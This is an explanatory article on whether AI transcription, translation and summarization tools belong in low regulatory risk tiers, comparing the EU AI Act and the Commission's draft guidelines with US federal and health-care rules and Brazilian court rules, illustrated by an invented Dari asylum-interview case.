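# Are AI translation, summarization and transcription low-risk? How risk tiers treat them and what the evidence shows

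## Risk tiers and the three language tasks

Risk-based AI regulation sorts systems into classes, called risk tiers, and applies the same rules to every system in a tier because lawmakers expect similar harm from them. The best-known example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It bans a few practices, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires some transparency about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone.

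Risk-tier schemes often place software that transcribes speech, translates text or summarizes documents in a low tier, on the grounds that it only prepares material for a person who then makes the decision. But hospitals, police forces, courts and asylum offices also use this software, and a wrong word there can end up in a file on which someone's treatment or freedom depends.

### Why regulators sort systems by risk

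The official reason for the risk tiers is to keep regulation proportionate. The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 26* page, ties the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks that a system can create. Most AI poses little risk. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as typical examples. Inspecting a spam filter as thoroughly as a system that marks school exams would take up money and inspectors for little benefit.

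Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe two steps in sorting AI systems into risk tiers. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights against the system's purpose. Then they ask whether a rule would reduce that harm enough to justify its burden on companies and authorities. The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on its purpose. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work, but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

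In the Act, "risk" means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The definition leaves open how to combine them. The obvious method is to multiply the two for each possible event $E$ and add up the results:

$$\text{expected risk} = \sum_E P(E) \times s(E)$$

Gasiola and colleagues think that scoring risk by combining probability and severity fits the Act badly, because a terrible but very rare harm would get a low score. In their "severity-first" reading, lawmakers chose the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include asylum, policing and courts, by how bad the harm could be. Low probability matters only later, when a provider argues that its particular system should escape the high tier.

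*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds no major framework that defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. A risk tier is therefore a judgement that lawmakers made in advance about a kind of use, and they can assign it without knowing anything about how well a given product works. Tiers can also be hard to apply. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports an earlier study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which examined more than 100 AI systems and classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%.

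### What a high tier costs

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. A company that sells interview software to an asylum office is a provider and the office is a deployer; an office that builds its own tool is both. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

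Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, says providers of high-risk systems are responsible for risk and quality management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. They must also complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale, followed by CE marking (the EU's product mark) and registration. Breaches could bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the duties on Annex III uses.

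Estimates of the bill vary enormously, partly because they count different things:

- The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the paperwork, meaning documentation and the provision of information, at about €8,000 per system.
- CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the think tank that costed the draft law for the Commission, has €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality management system and another €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only a firm that has no such system yet would pay all of that.
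- A German industry association arrives at €300,000 a year in operating costs and more than €200,000 for certification. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a polemic against the Act, cites these figures.

These cost estimates are all forecasts, and most of the technical standards explaining how to comply are still missing. Commission staff expect compliance to cost about a third more without them. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one, on quality management. Even the middle estimate is a large expense for a small company with one transcription product, though much less of a problem for a large firm that already has the procedures in place.

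A provider has an incentive to describe its product as a mere aid to reading. Gasiola and colleagues call the wider temptation to understate risk "risk hacking". A provider that collects little data about failures will observe few of them, and if it assigns zero probability to failures it has never observed, it will calculate their risk as zero.

### An invented asylum interview

The following case is invented. An asylum office records an interview with an applicant from Afghanistan who speaks Dari, one of the country's two main languages. Software transcribes the recording, translates the transcript into English and summarizes the translation for the caseworker who will decide the claim. In a careful English rendering, the applicant says:

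> "I did not see who took my brother that night. The neighbour said he had a police radio."

The transcript can lose a negation. In Dari, *nadidam* means "I did not see" and *didam* means "I saw". If a cough covers the first syllable of *nadidam*, the transcript can show the applicant claiming to have seen something they denied seeing.

Dari has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a human or machine translator has to choose between them. The rendering above already uses one of them. "They" is not a clean alternative, because it could suggest several abductors. The sentence is also ambiguous about whether the radio belonged to the abductor or the neighbour, and a translation can remove that ambiguity without anyone noticing.

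A summary can drop "the neighbour said". The caseworker then reads that the man who took the brother carried a police radio, which sounds like something the applicant witnessed. This error and the lost "not" are worse together than either is alone, because they produce a coherent account that the applicant never gave, in which the applicant saw the abductor and the abductor had a police radio. If the applicant later repeats the original version, the caseworker may take it for a contradiction.

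### How the software produces its text

Most current systems for the three tasks work in broadly the same way. A neural network takes in the source and writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already written. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the output and repeats the step. For a source $x$ and an output of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole output is

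$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The tasks differ mainly in what the input $x$ is. In transcription, $x$ is sound. The software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency, and the network turns those measurements into text. Some recognizers label each slice with characters or parts of words, which ties their output more closely to the audio, but they also choose the most likely label. In translation, $x$ is a text in another language. The network has learned from very large numbers of sentences that exist in both languages or, if it is a general language model, from text in many languages. In summarization, $x$ is a document together with an instruction such as a length limit. Many older summarizers copied whole sentences from the document, so they could leave things out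 but could not reword them. Current ones usually write new sentences.

The model generates every word of its output, even an exact quotation in a summary, by producing text that is likely given the source rather than by copying it. When the source is clear, the likely text is usually also the right text, which is why the tools are so useful. The output depends more on the model's learned patterns of what people tend to say if the source is faint or ambiguous.

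Suppose that after the cough the recognizer gives *nadidam* a probability of 0.45 and *didam* 0.55 (invented numbers). The transcript will normally contain *didam*, with nothing to distinguish it from the other words. Some products can display a confidence score, but a plain-text transcript leaves it out, and the translation model works from *didam*. If it translates that word correctly, someone who checks the translation against the transcript will find no error, because the error occurred during transcription.

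### Choices, errors and harm

People who disagree about whether these tools are low-risk are often answering different questions. Some ask whether the task requires interpretive choices, meaning choices between defensible outputs that differ in meaning or emphasis. Others ask how often the system makes errors, or how much harm those errors cause.

How much judgement a task requires does not determine how dangerous it is. Translating a pop song for a fan site involves a choice in nearly every line, but very little depends on any of them. Transcribing a dose that a doctor reads aloud involves almost no choice, since the doctor said either "fifteen" or "fifty", but the wrong number could kill the patient. In the asylum interview, the lost "not" is a mechanical error that any Dari speaker could correct from a clean recording, yet the whole claim may depend on it. The choice of "he" does require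 judgement, but it is quite possibly harmless.

The legal definition of risk covers probability and severity, but not interpretive choice as such. Choice still matters because it makes errors harder to count. To say that a system errs in 2% of cases, a tester needs to know which outputs are correct, and a summary may have dozens of acceptable versions. A tester could mark the summary without "the neighbour said" as correct, since it mentions the radio and every summary leaves something out, even though it would give the caseworker a false belief.

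An error rate is different from a probability of harm. Harm occurs only if the system makes an error, nobody catches it, and it affects what happens to the person. The probability of harm is the product of these three probabilities, each conditional on the step before, so it can be far lower than the error rate. A system that garbles every tenth place name may hurt nobody if the caseworker checks the names on a map, while a system that almost never errs can do more damage if its errors are fluent and involve words like "not".

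The probability also depends on which event it refers to, as Gasiola and colleagues insist. Suppose the recognizer drops a decisive "not" in one interview out of a thousand. For a single applicant the chance is 0.1%, which sounds negligible. An office that holds 3,000 interviews a year should expect three such transcripts, and has about a 95% chance of at least one. A provider could therefore quote 0.1% and a critic 95% for the same tool.

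### The reason for a low tier

The strongest argument for a low tier is that a person still makes the decision. A caseworker, for example, questions the applicant, weighs the evidence and signs the decision, while the software only helps with reading the file. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this argument in the AI Act's preamble. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, on ai-act-law.eu, covers systems that do not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. Its examples of preparatory work include "text and speech processing" and the "translation of initial documents".

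The argument is stronger when the tools are compared with the alternatives. A caseworker who knows no Dari cannot use a forty-page bundle of letters until a translator is free, but a rough machine translation can show within minutes which two pages need a professional. Human interpreters and note-takers also mishear and leave things out. If heavy regulatory duties drove the specialized products off the market, some offices would go back to handwritten notes and some of their staff would probably paste the letters into a chatbot they use at home, and neither practice is obviously safer for the applicant.

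All of this affects the chance that somebody catches the error, which depends on what the reader can see. A caseworker who speaks Dari and has the recording can find the missing syllable in a few seconds if they have a reason to look. A caseworker who doesn't speak Dari has only the English text, and nothing in the sentence "I saw who took my brother that night" suggests an error.

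## Classifying a language tool under the EU AI Act

A company that sells interview software to an asylum office decides for itself whether the product is a high-risk system, using the test in Article 6 of the AI Act. The most detailed guide to that test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026. Its many examples include several tools for transcription, translation or summarization.

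The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It will probably still influence national authorities, because they need a starting point. Secure Privacy, a vendor of privacy software, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the examples below could still change.

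### Intended purpose and listed uses

A system can become high-risk through EU product-safety law, as medical devices can, or because its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, as with asylum, police and court tools. The provider therefore starts with the intended purpose. The Act treats any other use by customers as misuse, which is not part of the intended purpose even when it is foreseeable.

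The maker of a general transcription app usually cannot avoid the high-risk category just by never mentioning asylum. If a provider presents a product as suitable for nearly anything and does not consistently exclude the high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning asylum work in the terms of service is not enough if the company's website shows a caseworker using the app.

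A customer can change the classification too. An asylum office that takes a general language model and sets it up to look for contradictions in applicants' statements becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of that role. An amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to help such a customer with documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

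The next step is to compare the purpose with Annex III. The annex names eight areas, but a tool is not high-risk merely because a police force or a court uses it. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, and the list is exhaustive. Four entries matter most for language tools:

- Point 5(d) covers evaluating and classifying emergency calls, and deciding whom to send help to first.
- Point 6(c) covers evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions.
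- Point 7(c) covers helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.
- Point 8(a) covers helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts.

The wording of these entries differs a lot in breadth, which explains most of the results below, including some odd ones. Almost anything a caseworker uses on an open case could help to "examine" an asylum application, and the European Commission says point 7(c) covers early steps such as analysing what an applicant said in an interview. Point 6(c) covers only judging whether evidence is reliable. Outsourcing makes no difference, since a private agency that does the work for a public authority counts as acting on its behalf.

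At this step, human involvement also "has no effect on the classification", according to the Commission, because it cannot change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so oversight can hardly be a reason for taking a system out of that tier.

### The four filter conditions

A system with a listed purpose is high-risk unless it passes the filter in Article 6(3). Lawmakers reasoned that some tasks within a sensitive procedure do not materially influence the decision, meaning they do not affect its substance and thereby its outcome. A provider has to meet only one of four conditions. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

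A *narrow procedural task* is limited work such as sorting files or changing their format. In the Commission's visa example, software may convert scanned documents into text for indexing and put them into fixed folders. It may not label them "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgement about the evidence. A narrow procedural task can happen in the middle of an assessment.

Software that corrects the grammar of a finished asylum decision meets the condition on *improving completed human work*. The Commission also accepts software that puts human-validated content into a more accessible form. Machine-translating a signed decision for the applicant might therefore qualify, although the Commission doesn't give this example. The improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal position, and a mistranslated appeal deadline could easily do that.

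The condition on *detecting decision-making patterns* is for software that compares finished decisions with earlier ones. It has little to do with language tools.

Most language tools will rely on the condition for a *preparatory task*, which is work done before the assessment begins. Under Recital 53, this condition covers "text and speech processing" and "translation of initial documents" because the possible impact on the later assessment is "very low".

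The recital's wording supports language tools less firmly than it first seems to. A birth certificate submitted with an application is an initial document, but the record of a four-hour interview about persecution hardly qualifies as one. The recital also doesn't mention summarization, unless that counts as text processing. The Commission's asylum examples therefore go further than the recital clearly requires.

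A provider can use human involvement only as evidence that a tool's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. It cannot lower the tool's tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This weakens the main argument for a low tier, which is that a caseworker still signs the decision. The Commission doesn't follow its own rule perfectly. Part of its reason for exempting a tool that helps commanders decide where to station firefighters is that human analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities.

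### Profiling and combined systems

Even a system that meets a filter condition stays high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Software used in asylum interviews always processes personal data automatically, so whether it profiles depends on whether it evaluates the speaker. Software that only produces a plain transcript doesn't. Software that writes a summary describing the applicant as evasive comes close to profiling, and would lose the exemption anyway because it judges credibility.

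Extra features can make a speech tool high-risk. The European Commission treats software that infers an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech as high-risk when the authority uses the result in its reasoning. Police software that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone does not count as a lie detector if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, but its provider must still check whether it recognizes emotions, because emotion recognition is listed separately in Annex III.

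The rule on combined systems will probably apply to many products as companies add features. When several AI components together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system, even if some would be exempt alone. Suppose the asylum office's software has modules for transcription, translation and summarization, and the company adds one that flags contradictions with the applicant's earlier statements. Flagging credibility-relevant contradictions is high-risk under point 7(c), so the whole product becomes high-risk and the transcription module loses its exemption.

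Selling the modules separately helps only if customers can use them independently. A separate module must also not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of a case. Read literally, a transcription module fails this condition if another firm's contradiction checker uses its transcripts, even if the transcription company doesn't know about it. Since classification follows intended purpose, the answer presumably depends on whether the company's documentation offers that connection, but the Commission does not discuss the case.

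The original three modules without the contradiction checker are probably still exempt. Their joint output is a summary of a translation of a transcript, and if the summary is neutral the Commission's asylum example appears to cover it. This rule combines the functions of the modules but takes no account of how their errors combine. If each module handles a given sentence correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent (both invented assumptions), the chain gets the sentence right with probability

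$$0.98^3 \approx 0.94$$

so the caseworker would face about three times as many wrong sentences as any single module produces.

### Documenting and registering an exemption

Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, without an authority's advance approval. Before the system goes on the market, the provider writes an assessment that describes the system's intended purpose and explains why it falls under Annex III, which filter condition the provider relies on and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. National market surveillance authorities can request this document, re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around them.

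The provider must then register itself and the system in an EU database. The amendment kept this duty, although the Commission's original proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would have abolished it for exempted systems. The EU's data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported keeping the duty in their joint opinion on the proposal, delivered on 20 January 2026.

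The final amendment keeps the registration requirement, as the data protection bodies wanted. In it, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the form by deleting points 7 and 9 of section B of Annex VIII. Point 7 had required a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 had required a list of the countries where the system was available. Providers must still state the intended purpose and the filter condition. Someone who looks up a tool in the public database can therefore see that its provider claims it performs a preparatory task, but can't see the provider's reasons.

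Outsiders can't find out even that much about asylum and police tools. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 49* page puts these registrations, including those of exempted systems, in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can access. The entry also omits the filter condition. The article still requires the information in point 9, which no longer exists, apparently because a cross-reference was missed. The Commission's draft guidelines encourage buyers to check a claimed exemption in the database. An asylum office without access to the secure section would have to ask the vendor for the assessment instead, and an applicant's lawyer would first have to know that the tool exists.

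The amendment postpones the Annex III rules, including Article 6, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It does not postpone the part of the Act that covers registration, but a provider can hardly register an exemption under a filter that does not yet apply.

A high-risk system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same applies to later units of the same model if at least one unit was sold before the deadline. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Providers of speech and language products often replace the underlying model, so they will have to judge which updates count as significant.

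### The Commission's examples

The European Commission discusses language tools under several entries of Annex III and classifies quite similar software differently. In the table, "outside" means the tool is not listed in Annex III, and "exempt" means it is listed but passes the filter.

| Tool | Entry | Result | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text for court hearings | 8(a) | Outside | Summarizing or selecting the key arguments |
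| Transcripts, translations and neutral summaries of asylum interviews | 7(c) | Exempt as preparatory | Adding content, judging credibility, linking statements to the law |
| Police transcription and translation | 6(c) | Outside | Evaluating whether evidence is reliable |
| Transcription of emergency calls, with keywords | 5(d) | Outside | Evaluating or classifying the call |
| Summaries of published judgments in a case-law database | 8(a) | Exempt as narrow procedural | Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a pending case |

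The court transcription tool turns recordings of hearings into text for the case file. It separates the speakers, adds punctuation and corrects legal terms and names. The Commission concedes that such transcripts can become part of the evidence and that "inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights". It still places the tool outside point 8(a), because making a record is not researching or interpreting facts. In a footnote, it calls the work largely clerical, which would also fit Recital 61's exclusion of purely administrative court tasks such as removing names from judgments.

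That description fits most of what the tool does, but not its correction of terms. When the software corrects a term, it replaces what the speaker seemed to say with what a speaker in a courtroom would be more likely to say. This usually improves the transcript, but it is also an interpretation, and the judge who reads the transcript will not see that one was made.

A judge can use software to search the transcript for the moment when someone discussed a topic without changing the software's classification. The Commission says its conclusion "could be different" if the system also summarizes or selects the key arguments. If a party's lawyer uses the same summarizer on the same hearing, point 8(a) does not apply, because lawyers do not act on behalf of the court.

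Other court summaries are treated differently depending on the system. Software that turns a judgment into a plain-language press summary is outside the list because it is an administrative aid. A case-law database that summarizes published decisions is exempt. But in its general explanation of point 8(a), the Commission treats a system as probably high-risk if it identifies "the relevant legal aspects" and summarizes the text. The best explanation for this pattern is how closely the summary relates to a pending case. A bad summary of a published judgment can mislead a judge, but the judge can look the judgment up. In a pending case, the judge may read a summary instead of the arguments themselves.

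One of the Commission's examples doesn't fit that explanation. The Commission places software that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence in a pending case outside point 8(a), on the grounds that it organizes material without evaluating it. But if two witnesses give different dates for the same meeting, the software has to choose one date, show both, or treat them as two meetings, and only showing both clearly avoids interpreting the facts.

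In asylum cases, the Commission exempts software "intended to transcribe interviews, translate interview transcripts or produce neutral summaries", provided that it does not advise on next steps or suggest outcomes. Software may also highlight word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and earlier statements, but it loses the exemption if it labels one of those differences as a credibility concern.

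Police transcription and translation appear in a list of tasks that involve working with evidence but not judging its reliability, alongside indexing, search and timeline reconstruction. Summarization isn't on the list, but the list only gives examples, so a tool that merely shortens a witness statement is probably outside point 6(c) too. A tool that comments on whether the statement is internally consistent falls within point 6(c), because the Commission counts internal consistency as part of reliability.

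In the emergency-call example, the tool transcribes calls with poor sound, or from callers who are panicking or can hardly communicate, and picks out relevant keywords. The Commission places it outside point 5(d) because it helps the call-taker without classifying the call. A similar tool that transcribes a call, compares it with past calls and checks it for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk.

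The Commission says the tool helps because call-takers no longer have to ask callers to repeat themselves. But asking again is the simplest way to catch a misheard address, and the tool is meant for the calls on which speech software is most likely to get words wrong. It might still save lives on balance, because seconds matter and a panicking caller may be no clearer the second time. Its classification does not depend on whether it does more good than harm.

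### What "outside" and "exempt" mean for the provider

A provider whose tool falls under Annex III but is exempt through the filter procedure must write an assessment and register the tool. It can keep the assessment in its own files, but an authority can demand it. These duties don't apply to a tool outside Annex III, and its provider doesn't have to tell anyone that it considered the question.

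Neither provider has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Their customers are also exempt from the duties of deployers of such systems, including the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public bodies must carry out before using most high-risk systems. The amended Act still requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support AI literacy among its staff. Data protection law also applies as before, so a particular use can be unlawful even if the system isn't high-risk.

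The distinction can give strange results, because the same tool, with the same error rate, can carry different duties depending on its intended use. The European Commission counts courts as authorities under point 7 when they hear appeals against asylum decisions. A transcription tool intended for those appeals would therefore fall under point 7(c), and its provider would have to document and register the exemption. If the provider sold the tool only for commercial disputes, it would have to do neither.

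This is partly because lawmakers listed specific uses, and any such list will include some uses and leave out similar ones. A tool that falls outside the list can therefore still make harmful errors. A wrong word in a criminal trial can lead to someone's imprisonment, but the court's transcription tool is outside the list because it does a different job from the one in point 8(a).

### Problems with the draft's reasoning

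The Commission is much stricter about omissions in some exempt tools than in summaries. It exempts software that organizes an asylum file only if the software works without "omitting any items", and software that extracts location data from a phone only if it delivers all the data, "without preferring one piece of information over another". No summary can meet that standard. A 600-word summary of a 12,000-word interview cuts 95% of the length, and the software selects what to keep.

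In its discussion of lie detectors, the European Commission refers to "neutral, non-prioritised summaries". This is close to a contradiction, because shortening an account means deciding which parts matter. The Commission itself lists "prioritising issues" among the ways a system materially influences an asylum decision.

A caseworker with a summary can still open the full transcript, whereas one whose file organizer hides a medical report may never know the report exists. This is a reasonable defence of summaries, but it holds only if caseworkers do open the transcript, and much of the time a summary saves comes from not opening the transcript.

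A more workable reading is that a neutral summary must not contain arguments for an outcome. The hypothetical summary that drops "the neighbour said" would mislead the caseworker, but it passes this test because it contains no recommendation or comment on credibility.

A preparatory output must also be a "general input or factor", such as supplementary information. The Commission gives the example of a tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, and says such a tool does not "analyse nor evaluate the concrete cases at hand". An interview transcript isn't general or supplementary in this sense. It concerns one applicant, and in many asylum cases the applicant's own account is the most important evidence in the file.

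The asylum exemption can be justified if "general" means only that the output contains no specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The Commission draws that contrast in the same paragraph, and a transcript contains no recommendation. But this reading leaves out the recital's reason for the exemption, which is that the output has very little impact on the assessment that follows. A transcript can greatly affect that assessment without recommending anything, because the assessment is largely based on what the transcript contains.

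The Commission's explanation of the filter does not resolve this. The Commission says there is no separate check on whether a system is dangerous, so a tool that meets one condition can be exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". It also says that authorities should interpret every condition in light of the rule against material influence. Both statements lead to the same result for a tool that sorts scanned passports. A tool that transcribes asylum interviews easily meets one condition, because transcription comes before the assessment, but it is clearly harder to reconcile with the rule against material influence.

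Tools that fabricate, meaning they produce output with no basis in the source, are the hardest to classify. The Commission says that an asylum tool loses its exemption if it goes beyond transcribing, translating or summarizing, "for example by introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". It doesn't say whether this covers only additions the tool is designed to make, such as a paragraph of background on the applicant's country, or also those it makes by mistake.

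If mistakes count, hardly any current tool is safely exempt, because software that generates text can always add something that was not in the source. Even good translation would be hard to exempt. A translator who renders the gender-neutral Dari pronoun as "he" adds a gender that the applicant's sentence did not specify.

If only deliberate additions count, fabrications don't affect the classification. This reading fits the Act better, because the provider classifies the system before selling it, based on its intended purpose, and no company intends its software to invent testimony. A tool that adds false content to one interview in five would then be in the same tier as one that does so once in ten thousand. The Commission gives no error threshold for any of these tools.

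A position between the two readings may be possible. A provider whose own tests show that the product regularly invents content would have trouble claiming that it merely transcribes. A market surveillance authority re-examining the classification might well make that argument, but the Commission has not made it.

The Commission cites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as a reason why lie-detection software at the border is high-risk even when an official makes the final decision. It does not raise this problem for transcripts or translations. Yet an official may well be more sceptical of lie-detection software than of a transcript or translation that looks like an ordinary interview record.

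Under this scheme, a provider can get an exemption without measuring how often its tool is wrong. The Commission's list of what the assessment must cover includes purpose, filter condition and profiling, but not an error rate. Only providers in the high-risk tier must show that their systems are accurate enough for their purpose. An asylum office that buys an exempt tool will have to ask the provider for error rates or run its own tests.

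## How other rules treat the same tools

The preamble to the EU's AI Act gives the translation of initial documents as an example of work with very little impact on a decision. The White House, by contrast, has twice put translation on a list of federal agency uses that it presumes to be serious. Other rules on translation, summarization and transcription depend less on the task. Some depend on how important the text is, and others on whether somebody checks the output or a doctor relies on it.

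### Translation in US federal agencies

The American lists appear in instructions to government agencies, so they bind the agency that uses a tool and not the company that sells it. Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the earlier list. Shalanda Young was then the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum, known as M-24-10, created a category of "rights-impacting" AI and put two kinds of translation in it by default:

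- translating official communication to a person, where the responses are legally binding
- live interpretation or translation for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision, if no competent interpreter or translator is present

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025. The new administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and with less bureaucracy, but it kept translation on the list, now as a "high-impact" use. The entry covers translation "when responses are legally binding" or when the interaction directly informs an agency decision or action.

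The 2025 entry is broader in one respect, because it no longer matters whether an interpreter is present. For example, it can cover an asylum officer's use of a translation app while a staff interpreter listens and corrects it. Young's entry on live translation did not cover that arrangement. The 2025 entry also drops the word "live", so it may cover written statements, although it is unclear whether reading a letter counts as an "interaction".

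In another respect, the 2025 list is narrower. Young's presumption applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while the 2025 list requires the AI to serve as "a principal basis" for the decision. A machine-translated birth certificate that settles one minor point in a large file might have met the old test, but it probably fails the new one.

If a claim depends on the applicant's account and the officer speaks no Dari, the officer is deciding on the software's English text, which is arguably then a principal basis for the decision. An agency could argue that a translation is never a principal basis, since the decision rests on what the applicant said and the translation is only a means of reading it. That argument is less convincing, because it would leave the translation entry with almost nothing to cover.

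A high-impact use remains high-impact even if a human oversees it. An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it. If the vendor won't reveal how the model works, the Executive Office of the President says the agency can send the service sample inputs and examine the outputs. The agency must also write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the tool review it, monitor the tool and train its operators. People affected by a decision must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

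Young's memorandum also provided for people to opt out of AI in favour of a human, with exceptions such as undue hardship for the agency. The 2025 list of minimum practices has no general opt-out.

Agencies can avoid these duties in several ways. An official can decide in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. But agencies must generally publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with its justification. The public will find less in the EU database, where providers no longer have to explain why they consider a listed system exempt.

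Neither memorandum lists transcription or summarization. The 2025 list is not exhaustive, so a summary that an officer reads instead of the interview could still be high-impact under the general definition, but the agency would have to decide that it is. In the invented asylum case, the presumption would cover the translation module but not the transcription module that dropped the word "not".

The memorandum covers only part of the American government. It excludes national security systems, and its high-impact rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies. It does not cover state and local police or the ordinary courts, but it does cover immigration courts because they are part of the Department of Justice.

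### Machine translation in American health care

American health care has a rule that sorts texts instead of systems. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform law, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including discrimination by national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spelled out the language duties in a 2024 regulation. Under the text in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a hospital may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any one of these conditions holds:

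- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

A surgical consent form meets all three conditions. A cafeteria menu normally meets none, though its allergy warnings meet at least one. The same software can therefore need a human reviewer for one document and not for the next, and a risk tier assigned to the whole system cannot reflect that difference. The hospital has to decide for each document, and someone on a busy ward may well get it wrong.

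The provision on reviewing machine translation doesn't fit spoken interpretation very well. *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, reports that HHS describes machine translation as "text based", which doesn't match an app that interprets a conversation aloud. The hospital also has a separate duty to offer a qualified interpreter whenever the regulation requires interpretation. It cannot rely on an unqualified bilingual adult instead, except in an emergency or when the patient privately asks for that person through a qualified interpreter, so it would be inconsistent to let a phone app fill that role.

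The requirement for human review predates the 2024 regulation. When HHS explained an earlier version, according to Slator, it conceded that automatic translation of medical documents could cause "very serious misunderstandings". It accepted machine translation of written documents only if a qualified translator checked the text and edited it as needed. Translation software has improved greatly since then, but the 2024 regulation makes no exception for better systems and sets no error rate below which a hospital can skip the review.

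The requirement is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the same regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the one on translation, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

In July 2026 HHS weakened a related protection by ending liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate (disparate-impact liability). Bad translation usually harms patients in this unintended way. But LeadingAge, an American association of aged-care providers, points out that the change is limited to Title VI. The Section 1557 regulation directly requires hospitals to have critical translations reviewed, and a hospital that skips the review violates it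 regardless of intent.

Section 1557's translation rule does not cover an English summary of an English consultation. An AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation and drafts a note, might get a dose wrong. If the hospital then translates the note for the patient, the required review covers only the translation, so the wrong dose will probably go unnoticed.

### Transcription and summaries in Brazilian courts

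Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution covers AI that the courts use, and an annex sorts those uses into high and low risk. Transcribing audio and video to help a judge is low-risk if a responsible person does the final review. Summarizing documents is also low-risk if a human supervises it, as part of a broader entry on routine case management.

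Brazil's high-risk entries resemble the uses that the EU lists for courts. They include weighing evidence, interpreting facts as crimes, and drawing conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts. But Brazil is more lenient than the European Commission about summaries. It accepts document summaries in general terms, while the Commission's draft guidelines leave open whether summarizing a hearing's key arguments for the judge makes a tool high-risk.

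The two schemes also differ on human review. Under the Commission's draft, adding human review cannot lower a tool's tier. In Brazil, however, review is part of what makes transcription low-risk, so a court that files transcripts without reading them is not doing what the low-risk entry describes.

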